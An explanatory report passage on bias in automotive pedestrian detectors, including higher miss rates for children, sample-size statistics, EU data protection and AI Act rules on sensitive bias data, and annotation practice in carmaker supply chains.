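The European draft standard prEN 18283 should turn these two paragraphs into a procedure. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version dated November 2026. The draft covers bias from data and from engineering decisions, such as the design of the algorithm. It includes bias that the provider and deployer don't want "according to their specification". Pedestrians don't write that specification, so whether it addresses bias against them depends largely on whether the company considered them.

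Davenport's outline of the June 2025 draft separates reducing a bias from reducing its impact. Adding images of children would reduce the bias in the data. Lowering the confidence threshold for small figures might prevent some misses without changing the data. The clause on measuring bias was unfinished, and the outline includes a request for help with it.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure that skips the final vote, so the committee deals with comments on the draft only in the next version. If prEN 18283 takes this route, a consumer group that asks for separate miss rates for children may have to wait for the second edition.

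ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international document available since 2021, defines 23 types of bias, according to Smith's slides *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023). *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of standardisation, points out that the document is a technical report and not a standard. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) groups the sources of bias into human thinking, data and engineering decisions.

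The report also describes several measures of fairness. *Equality of opportunity* suits a detector best, because it compares how often the system correctly finds the members of each group:

gap = miss rate for children − miss rate for adults

*Equalised odds* also compares false alarms, which doesn't work here because an object mistaken for a pedestrian, such as a bin, has no age or skin tone. None of these measures determines how large a gap is acceptable.

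### How often do detectors miss children?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed comparison, first published as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and in its final version as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight research detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and the US dataset BDD100K. Two people independently labelled the age group and gender of each pedestrian who was at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, and an arbitrator settled disagreements.

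On average, the detectors missed about 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. All eight missed children more often than adults. The table shows four of the detectors. Its adult figures come from a check that used a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Share of children missed | Share of adults missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.1% | 5.2% | 20.9 |
| YOLOX | 42.5% | 12.7% | 29.8 |
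| CSP | 50.4% | 37.5% | 12.9 |
| PRNet | 61.3% | 44.4% | 16.9 |

A rule that limited only the gap in miss rates between adults and children would favour CSP over Faster R-CNN, although CSP misses almost twice as many children. CSP's gap is smaller mainly because it is bad at finding adults. A sensible rule would limit the miss rate for each group before comparing groups.

The detectors also did worse in the dark. In the first version of the study, the gap for children grew from 22 points by day to 27 at night, although the night figure comes from only about 70 children. The detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate by day, but at night their miss rate was 3.5 points higher for women.

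Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. To check whether this imbalance explained the higher miss rate for children, Li and colleagues repeatedly removed adults at random, and the gap hardly changed. But removing adults at random should barely change their miss rate, so the check provides little evidence about whether the detectors missed children because their *training* data had too few of them.

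Size may also explain why detectors miss children more often than adults, though the danger to the child is the same whatever the cause. Children have smaller bounding boxes, and detectors often miss small figures of any age. Engineers could test this by comparing detection rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels. If the gap disappears, a sharper camera may help more than extra images of children.

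The study tested research models on single images. A car tracks people over many frames and may also have radar, so the study doesn't show that production cars miss 44% of children. Its results do agree with an older paper, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019), which found higher miss rates for children in all 24 leading methods of the time.

### The skin-tone figure that didn't last

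The first version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed people with darker skin 7.5 percentage points more often than people with lighter skin. The figure spread through a King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. Most of this gap came from two of the eight detectors. YOLOX missed 39% of people with darker skin and 8% of people with lighter skin, and RetinaNet missed 39% and 11%. The gaps for the other six were under 3.5 points, and three of those six missed people with lighter skin more often.

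Those large gaps do not appear in the final version, so the 7.5% figure is superseded. The final version divides the images into three levels of contrast, and the average gap is below one percentage point at each. YOLOX misses fewer than 5% of people with darker skin at every level.

In an earlier paper, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) did find that average precision on BDD100K was usually 4 to 10 points lower for people with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. However, their validation set had only 100 people with darker skin, which by their own calculation left a margin of error of 17 points. To confirm a five-point gap, they would have needed about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin, and they knew of no academic driving dataset that large.

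### What newer studies add

Real images make it hard to separate skin tone or age from everything else in the scene. Suppose a detector misses 5% of nearby people and 40% of distant people, whatever their age. In the test set, 60% of the children are far away but only 20% of the adults:

children: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%

adults: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

The detector performs equally well for children and adults at the same distance, yet their overall rates differ by 14 points. A real gap can also disappear in the overall rates.

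A simulator avoids this problem because engineers can change one thing at a time. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) tested DETR, a newer type of detector, on real photographs and on simulated pedestrians in fog and darkness. Skin tone and body size affected detection, but the effect depended on who else was in the scene, how bad the weather was and how far away the person stood, so there may be no single figure for "the skin-tone gap". Results from simulated pedestrians still need checking on real images.

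*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, with 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, for differences by posture instead of age or skin tone. The detectors were worse at finding people who had parallel legs or straight elbows, or who were seen from the side. The side-view weakness is serious because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears from that angle.

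Hidden legs also raised miss rates. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, hiding the left ankle added about 9 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and 32 for ALFNet. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest bias, so engineers don't necessarily have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

Even a perfect pedestrian detector wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because bias can arise after detection, when the vehicle decides whether to yield. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether large language models (LLMs) that make driving decisions yield to some pedestrians more readily than others. Human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias in yielding, and the paper reports that the models can inherit it.

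### Why 200 children are too few

Suppose a carmaker's test set has 200 labelled children and the detector misses 50 of them, or 25%. The 95% interval is:

25% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 25% ± 6 percentage points

The true miss rate for children could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 31%. If the detector misses 20% of 2,000 adults, the gap is five percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 11. The usual statistical test finds no significant difference, although the detector may miss children much more often.

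To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the company would need about 640 children and ten times as many adults. That is more children than Li and colleagues found in all four of their collections.

They report that three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer showed a significant age bias in rain, and suggest that rain may reduce bias. But the average gap was about 21 points in dry weather and almost 22 in rain. The gap probably lost its significance because the rain images showed so few children. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20.

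Requiring companies to report "no significant bias" would therefore reward them for using small test sets. An authority could instead require the upper end of the interval to be below a limit. If the limit were three percentage points, a detector that missed exactly 20% of both groups would need a test set of about 750 children and 7,500 adults to pass. A company with only 200 children in its test set would have to add more before the detector could pass.

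### Recording people who never agreed to it

A company has to film streets to find those children, and its recordings will contain faces and number plates. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to have a legal basis for recording them. It can't realistically ask everyone on a pavement for consent, so it will usually rely on *legitimate interests*. For this basis to apply, the company must have a genuine interest, such as road safety, the recording must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people filmed must not override it.

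A German data protection authority has accepted such recording in principle. In 2019, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen test car near Salzburg because of its unusual cameras, which were collecting data to test and train a system for avoiding accidents. The authority in Lower Saxony later fined the company €1.1 million, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022). The car lacked signs telling people about the cameras, and Volkswagen had no data processing contract with the firm that did the driving. Volkswagen also hadn't assessed the privacy risks beforehand or documented its protective measures. But the authority did not object to the drives themselves, partly because they served road safety.

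A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on ticket inspectors' body cameras makes those signs more important. People being filmed must get certain information immediately, and a warning sign can give the most important points, according to *GDPR* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. CADE's *CJEU clarifies GDPR transparency duties for body-worn cameras* explains that the duty applies even if the person does nothing but appear on camera. The same reasoning probably covers test cars, although few pedestrians can read a sign on a car passing at 50 km/h.

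A car that only detects people and keeps no video raises fewer data protection problems. After inspecting a Mercedes-Benz system, the data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg doubted that the GDPR applies if the car immediately converts its video into data without identifiers and irreversibly deletes the original. The authority would probably be stricter with cars that use extra cameras in place of other sensors, especially to save money, according to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR guidance for automated driving systems provided in Germany*. Carmakers that keep clips for retraining can't make the same argument, because they don't delete the video immediately.

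Taking clips from customers' cars requires another permission. EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a summary by the board of EU data protection authorities, treats a connected car like a computer or smartphone, so a company usually needs the user's prior consent to read data from it. The company can't make that consent a condition of buying the car. The board also recommends processing data inside the car where possible. Using the data of a pedestrian in the clip still requires a legal basis, because the driver's consent doesn't cover it.

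The rules also differ between countries. In *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*, a letter to a member of the European Parliament, the board's chair, Talus (2025), wrote that specific national requirements make full consistency harder to achieve. A carmaker that records in several countries may need to check each country's guidance.

### When a bias check needs sensitive data

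The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not age or gender. The ordinary rules therefore apply when a company measures the detection gap between children and adults, which is the largest that researchers have found. Skin-tone labels probably count as data about ethnic origin, and a wheelchair label may reveal something about a person's health.

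Article 4a of the AI Act, added in July 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024) analyses in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. The Future of Life Institute's reprint lists six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work.
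- The company limits reuse and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces direct identifiers with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the sensitive data were necessary.

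The ban on access by other parties would stop a camera supplier from giving its skin-tone labels to the carmaker. It may also rule out annotation contractors, although a contractor that only follows the provider's instructions might not count as another party. The supplier could still share the miss rates calculated with those labels if they didn't identify anyone.

The article also lets providers of other AI systems use sensitive data under the same conditions. According to recital 9 in the Official Journal of the European Union, lawmakers wanted to let companies start checking before the high-risk duties begin.

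Carmakers may nevertheless lose this permission, because Article 4a isn't on the short list of provisions that apply to high-risk vehicle systems. Until the high-risk classification takes effect in August 2028, a carmaker can argue that its detector is one of the "other" AI systems. After that date it can no longer argue this and needs an exception in the GDPR itself. If the Commission then copied the duty to examine bias into the vehicle approval rules without the permission, carmakers would have to look for differences in detection by skin tone with less freedom to measure them.

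Filming volunteers would avoid much of this difficulty. A company could get explicit consent from several hundred people with different skin tones and pay them to cross a test track at dusk. It could also control distance and clothing, which it can't do in street recordings. But volunteers who know they are in a test may walk differently, and they can withdraw their consent later.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

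The July 2026 amendment left the GDPR unchanged. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI dataset despite a company's efforts to avoid them. The exception would help with a street recording that happens to show someone leaving a clinic, but less with skin-tone labels, because a company creates those deliberately.

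The Commission also wanted to specify that information isn't personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt that change. None of the proposals has legal effect until Parliament and the Council adopt it.

### Do blurred faces harm training?

Blurring or replacing faces is the most common compromise. The nuScenes dataset, for example, was released with faces and number plates blurred. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous images, but blurring a face may not make an image anonymous if the person's clothes, gait and street still identify them.

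Altering only the faces in training images seems to have little effect on training. Yang and colleagues (2022) blurred the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found that recognition accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tested models on several collections, including street scenes filmed from cars, and found that replacing faces with realistic artificial ones reduced performance very little. Blurring or masking whole bodies reduced it much more, and using artificial bodies instead lessened the loss but did not eliminate it.

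This makes sense for distant pedestrians, because a person 30 pixels tall has a head about four pixels high, so blurring removes almost nothing. The risk is greater for people near the car, where the model could learn to treat the blur itself as a sign of a person. A carmaker should also compare miss rates for children before and after blurring. The program that finds the faces can have its own bias, and if it misses more children, it leaves more of their faces visible.

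### Deleting images while keeping records

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. People can also ask for their data to be erased, or object to processing that relies on legitimate interests. An accident investigator, however, may want to see an image more than ten years after it was recorded.

A pedestrian who asks a company to erase their image usually has to help find it, for example by giving a time and place. The company doesn't have to identify everyone in its archive to answer such requests, and running face recognition on the whole archive would make the privacy problem worse. The company may keep images it needs for a legal claim. That exception suits recordings of a crash, but it hardly justifies keeping millions of ordinary street scenes in case someone sues.

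Several compromises preserve part of the trail:

- *Two copies.* The company deletes the originals after a fixed period and keeps blurred versions. Investigators can still see the scene and the labels, but they can't exactly repeat training that used the originals.
- *A deletion record.* When engineers remove a frame, they create a new dataset version and record the date, the reason and the models trained on the old version.
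- *Saved results.* The company deletes the skin-tone labels, as Article 4a requires, but keeps the number of people in each group, the miss rates and the test code.

Saved results would prove that the company checked detector 31 for bias, but it would need the labels again to check detector 32. A company that retrains every few months could argue that it hasn't finished correcting the bias and may therefore keep the labels until their retention period ends. Article 4a doesn't specify whether correction ends with one model or continues through its successors.

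## How do carmakers and suppliers apply the requirements?

Carmakers and suppliers apply requirements on perception data largely through contracts and labelling guidelines, which several companies interpret in turn. Much of the public evidence comes from a few interview studies led by researchers in Gothenburg, Sweden. Their interviewees describe vague instructions, tight budgets and labels that nobody can trace to the rules behind them.

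### How "label all pedestrians" changes on the way down

The carmaker sets requirements for the whole car. A tier-1 supplier delivers a complete system, such as a camera with its detector, and tier-2 suppliers provide parts of it, including software and labelled images. The firm that labels the images may pass some of this work to subcontractors, whose annotators draw the bounding boxes.

Suppose a test car films a street where a parked van hides the lower legs of a woman about to cross. A shop window reflects a man on the opposite pavement. The table shows how the instructions could change.

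| Who | Instruction | Woman behind the van | Man's reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Detect everyone the car could hit | Detect her and her distance | Don't brake for it |
| System supplier | Label all pedestrians | Label her | Unclear |
| Annotation firm | Draw a box around the visible part of each person | Box ends at the van | Unclear |
| Annotator | Same, with a daily quota | Box ends at the van | Box, because it looks like a person |

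The annotator has followed the instruction, but both boxes cause problems. Software can estimate a pedestrian's distance from the bottom edge of the box:

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, the feet of a woman 20 metres away appear 70 pixels below the horizon. If a van hides her legs up to a height of 0.7 metres, the bottom of her bounding box is 35 pixels below the horizon, and the software estimates that she is 40 metres away.

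Drawing a box around a reflection and labelling it as a person trains the model to detect people in shop windows, so the car may brake for them. Leaving reflections unlabelled also has a drawback, because it trains the model to treat something that looks like a person as background. Annotators could mark reflections as areas to ignore in training and testing, but only if the guideline and the labelling tool allow it.

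*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports similar changes to carmakers' instructions. One interviewee, a university researcher, said the instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach annotators. An expert at an annotation firm said the firm frequently revises its clients' guidelines for efficiency, and that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages. Details can also be lost when teams label their own data. A machine-learning expert at a carmaker said these teams may explain the details in meetings, and people easily forget them.

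### Two papers, one set of interviews

In November 2025, the same research group published a second paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), on the instructions themselves. Both papers report 19 interviews with people from six companies and four research institutes, and their participant tables are identical. They give different interview dates but clearly analyse the same interviews, so a problem that appears in both papers is supported by only one set of evidence.

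The table lists 14 people from companies and five from research institutes. Only one carmaker took part, represented by four employees. Most interviews lasted about two hours. For the paper on errors, the researchers divided the transcripts into about 1,050 passages and sorted them by theme. They began with 64 candidate problems and dropped any that came up three times or fewer, which left 18. These are the problems practitioners talked about most, but a rarely mentioned error could still be the most dangerous.

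### Errors in labels and faults in the process

Saeeda and colleagues sort the 18 problems into completeness, accuracy and consistency. Eight of them are faults in how people organise the work, not errors in the data:

| Group | Errors in the data | Faults in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; missing rare cases; too many common conditions; unsynchronised sensors | No feedback loop; privacy rules poorly applied or documented |
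| Accuracy | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes; wrong level of detail; systematic bias | Insufficient guidance |
| Consistency | Annotators disagree; labels don't match across sensors | Ambiguous instructions; annotators don't know the purpose; information lost in hand-offs; little review or logging; no common standards |

Interviewees most often mentioned missing feedback, unbalanced data, insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions. One team used a US class list that did not include trams. In another case, nobody had decided whether a person on a scooter was a "relevant" pedestrian. Annotators also "rubber-stamped" labels that software had proposed.

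Labelling errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. If annotators occasionally miss a person, the training data still contains many correct examples of similar people. But if they always leave out people on scooters, the model learns to ignore them.

Tight budgets make such patterns harder to catch. In the paper on instructions, Saeeda and colleagues report that one team cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. Suppose an annotator has misapplied a rule to 20 boxes. The chance that a random check includes none of them is:

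at 10%: 0.90²⁰ = 12%

at 5%: 0.95²⁰ = 36%

Halving the checks therefore triples the chance of overlooking the mistake.

Less careful labelling may not save money. A data scientist at a supplier estimated that fixing labels costs three times as much as doing them properly the first time. If more careful work added 10% to the cost of labelling and prevented errors in 5% of the boxes, it would avoid repairs worth 15% of the original labelling cost. But unless the contract made the annotation firm pay for repairs, the firm would pay for the extra care and its customer would get the saving, so a firm that competes on price has little reason to check more.

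### What practitioners recommend

The recommendations fall into three groups: settle legal and safety requirements early, write better guidelines, and check quality throughout. Several would help with the woman and the reflection:

- Try the guideline on a small batch, then revise the parts that annotators find difficult.
- Explain what the labels are for, and show pictures of hard cases.
- Send unclear cases to an expert and record the decision.
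- Use software for routine labels, but have people check rare or dangerous scenes.
- Reward accuracy as well as speed.

Practitioners also recommend measuring how often annotators agree. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators look at 1,000 figures, and each classifies 950 as pedestrians. They give the same label to 950 figures, or 95%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.47. They agree on the obvious pedestrians, but of the 75 figures that at least one of them rejected, such as reflections and statues, both rejected only 25.

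High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are right. If both annotators label every reflection as a pedestrian, they agree perfectly and are both wrong.

These recommendations are practitioners' opinions, and the interviews didn't test whether they reduce errors. Saeeda and colleagues did ask four practitioners to review the list of 18 problems. A safety expert at a carmaker compared it to a catalogue of failure modes, and an engineer at a supplier would use it as a checklist for new projects. Their approval shows that the list makes sense to people in the industry, but not that using it improves a dataset.

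### What interviewees said about regulation and traceability

Interviewees mostly described the law as a source of uncertainty. One researcher found data protection rules unclear and said that companies wouldn't have to change annotation requirements later if they knew the legal expectations earlier. Another pointed to the AI Act's emphasis on data governance and documented assumptions. Saeeda and colleagues recommend aligning annotation requirements with the Act, which a carmaker can do voluntarily.

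According to the same paper, companies often combine their own rules with ISO/IEC 5259, IEEE P2801, ISO 26262 and SAE J3016. Of these, only ISO/IEC 5259 deals with data quality for machine learning in general. IEEE P2801 was a project on medical datasets, and SAE J3016 defines levels of driving automation. ISO/PAS 8800 fits the companies' work best, but it isn't on the list, probably because ISO published it during the interviews. The study therefore contains almost no information about how companies apply it.

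The evidence on traceability is contradictory. Saeeda and colleagues describe traceable, version-controlled guidelines as typical practice. But a head of research at a supplier told them, "We couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue", and wanted a record of which version of the guidelines each batch had followed. A researcher at another supplier called the process of defining requirements mostly "ad hoc". Saeeda and colleagues may be describing what companies aim for more than what they achieve.

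### Earlier and later interviews

A 2023 study by Heyn and co-authors, cited by Saeeda and colleagues, found gaps in how the Swedish car industry specified its data even before the AI Act.

For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker about overlap between training and evaluation data. All six who prepared data or developed and tested models had encountered such overlap, though some only in academic or personal projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another had found recordings of the same place from opposite directions, which a search for identical images would miss.

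Those who had encountered leakage at work said they had caught it long before production. This is only partly reassuring, because any leakage they didn't notice would go unreported. Three of the five authors also work for Volvo Cars, which has an interest in the result.

The engineers look for overlap by comparing GPS positions or using a model that measures how similar two images are. But Babu and colleagues found that preventing leakage depends mostly on experience. One system designer said they didn't consider leakage because splitting data was someone else's job. A verification engineer asked for a standard on how to split data, which the European draft on dataset quality might eventually provide.

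Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people between March and June 2025. Their study is only partly independent of the 2025 papers because it shares a lead author and part of its industry network with them. They describe how written requirements fall behind the model. For example, engineers may retrain a detector to predict where pedestrians will walk while the requirements still cover only detection, so nobody has set a limit for wrong predictions. Abbaspour and colleagues also call the fast pace of dataset development a primary challenge for safety work.

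Two interviewees judge accuracy by different rules. One judges a system by its result in the worst scenario. The other accepts a new version that does worse in some respect if it improves something more important. Suppose retraining lowers the miss rate for adults from 2% to 1% but raises it for wheelchair users from 5% to 8%. The new version fails under the first rule, but it could pass under the second if someone decides that the improvement for adults matters more. A carmaker and its supplier should agree on the rule before they see the results.

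### One set of controls for several rules

A supplier may have to meet ISO/IEC 42001 to satisfy an auditor, ISO/PAS 8800 because a carmaker asks for it, and the AI Act for a detector it also sells to lift makers. A single check for label errors can provide evidence for all three, so companies can define one set of internal controls and map each control to every rule it helps them meet.

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, built such a mapping for transport systems in which cars, roadside equipment and cloud services share AI functions. They divided three documents into 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the US NIST framework. They then compared obligations in pairs:

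1. If both require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset, they become one control.
2. If one record can't serve as evidence for both, the control needs more than one document.
3. If everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, the first is stricter and sets the standard. If neither is stricter, the company has to meet both.

Labelling rules show why the third step matters. If one customer allows 2% label errors and another allows 1%, a supplier that keeps errors to 1% satisfies both. But if one customer wants a box around the visible part of a person and the other wants a box around the whole body, neither rule is stricter. Annotators then have to draw two boxes for anyone partly hidden, such as the woman behind the van.

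For data quality, the method starts with 12 obligations. It separates the examination of bias from the rest because bias requires a different action, and Article 10 sets the standard for data quality because it is the most detailed. Overall, the 154 obligations become 12 controls, which need 20 documents. Butt and colleagues then ran their software on four invented deployments:

| | City junction | Motorway | Bus corridor | Rural junction |
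|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI components | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Location of the AI | Car, roadside, cloud | Car, roadside, cloud | Roadside, cloud | Roadside |
| Average share of obligations covered | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 88.1% |
| Documents if kept separately | 37 | 37 | 36 | 16 |
| Documents if combined | 20 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Reduction | 45.9% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The reduction depends on the researchers' own estimate of how many documents a company would otherwise write. If the city junction needed 33 separate documents instead of 37, the reduction would fall to 39.4%.

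### What the mapping proves about the data

The software reads a short file listing each AI component, its location, its risk level and its owner. "Coverage" is the share of obligations for which the catalogue has an active control. The mapping does not show whether a dataset is any good, so a company could score 91.7% even if it labelled every reflection as a pedestrian.

The framework also scores 100% for traceability, which means that every obligation in the catalogue links to a control and a document. It doesn't mean that anyone can trace a box to the guideline behind it. Butt and colleagues write that the results don't establish operational compliance readiness, and they still plan to have independent practitioners check a sample of the mapping.

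The framework also fits an ordinary car poorly. Its data quality control applies to roadside and cloud systems but not to vehicles, because vehicles don't hold the training data. To get that control for a detector in a car, a user would therefore have to list both the detector and the cloud system on which the supplier trained it.

It also misclassifies vehicle safety components, placing them under Annex III of the AI Act, with duties from August 2026. They come under Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts them from the 37 obligations in the mapping. The mapping's three sources include neither the vehicle approval rules that do bind the carmaker nor ISO/PAS 8800.

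The framework distinguishes the company that produces evidence from the company responsible for it, and requires an agreement between them. Applying this to annotation contracts would still improve them. An annotation firm would have to deliver a report on its labels, and a named customer would have to accept or reject it.

The contract also has to define what counts as a good label. An engineer at a supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that annotation companies aimed for 95% accuracy and checked it manually. If partly hidden pedestrians account for 5% of the boxes, a company could mislabel all of them and still meet that target, so the contract needs a separate error limit for them.

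### Should AI rules stay within vehicle approval?

Industry associations want AI rules for cars to build on vehicle approval law. In *Driving AI adoption in automotive* (2025), the suppliers' association CLEPA calls on the EU to avoid duplicating the existing vehicle regulations. CLEPA, which also backed the shorter UN list of AI risks, wants the EU to align its AI rules with UN regulations and ISO standards. It says guidance should reflect how the automotive supply chain works, and that overly complex risk classifications could hold back small suppliers. The German carmakers' association, VDA, welcomed the Commission's plan in November 2025 to make the AI Act more "innovation-friendly", including simpler technical documentation for smaller companies.

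DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) urged lawmakers to move other sectors with their own product safety laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covers vehicles. It warned that overlapping and possibly conflicting assessments could delay certification, but lawmakers moved only machinery.

Vehicle law has no requirement for the training data of an emergency braking system, so a rule on that data would not duplicate an existing vehicle rule. The concern about overlap is still reasonable, because two authorities could examine the same detector, ask for different documents and disagree about whether it complies. Approval authorities also understand braking better than a general AI regulator would.

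ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary for the transport industry, explains that the Commission may adjust some of the amended AI Act's requirements for other sectors where sector law gives equal or higher protection. Vehicle systems are exempt whether or not vehicle law gives equal protection.

Direct duties under the Act would fill the gap without waiting for new approval rules. They would also strengthen the carmaker's position with its suppliers, because Article 25(4) would require suppliers to agree in writing on the information they provide. A common minimum standard would also make a firm that checks its labels properly less likely to lose a contract to one that doesn't.

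The interviews partly support this argument, since they show that budget limits reduce quality checks. But they also show that adding rules has limits. Article 10 doesn't specify what annotators should do with a reflection in a shop window, and they already struggle with long instructions. A company could respond to new duties by writing more documents without changing its labels, whether the duties applied directly or came through vehicle approval.

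Under either approach, an authority could reduce this risk by checking the data and the detector itself. For example, it could choose 200 independent scenes with partly hidden pedestrians, have its own annotators label them, and compare their labels with the supplier's. It could then run the detector on 200 similar scenes that the supplier had never seen. If the detector found every pedestrian, the authority could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1.5% of pedestrians in scenes of that kind.
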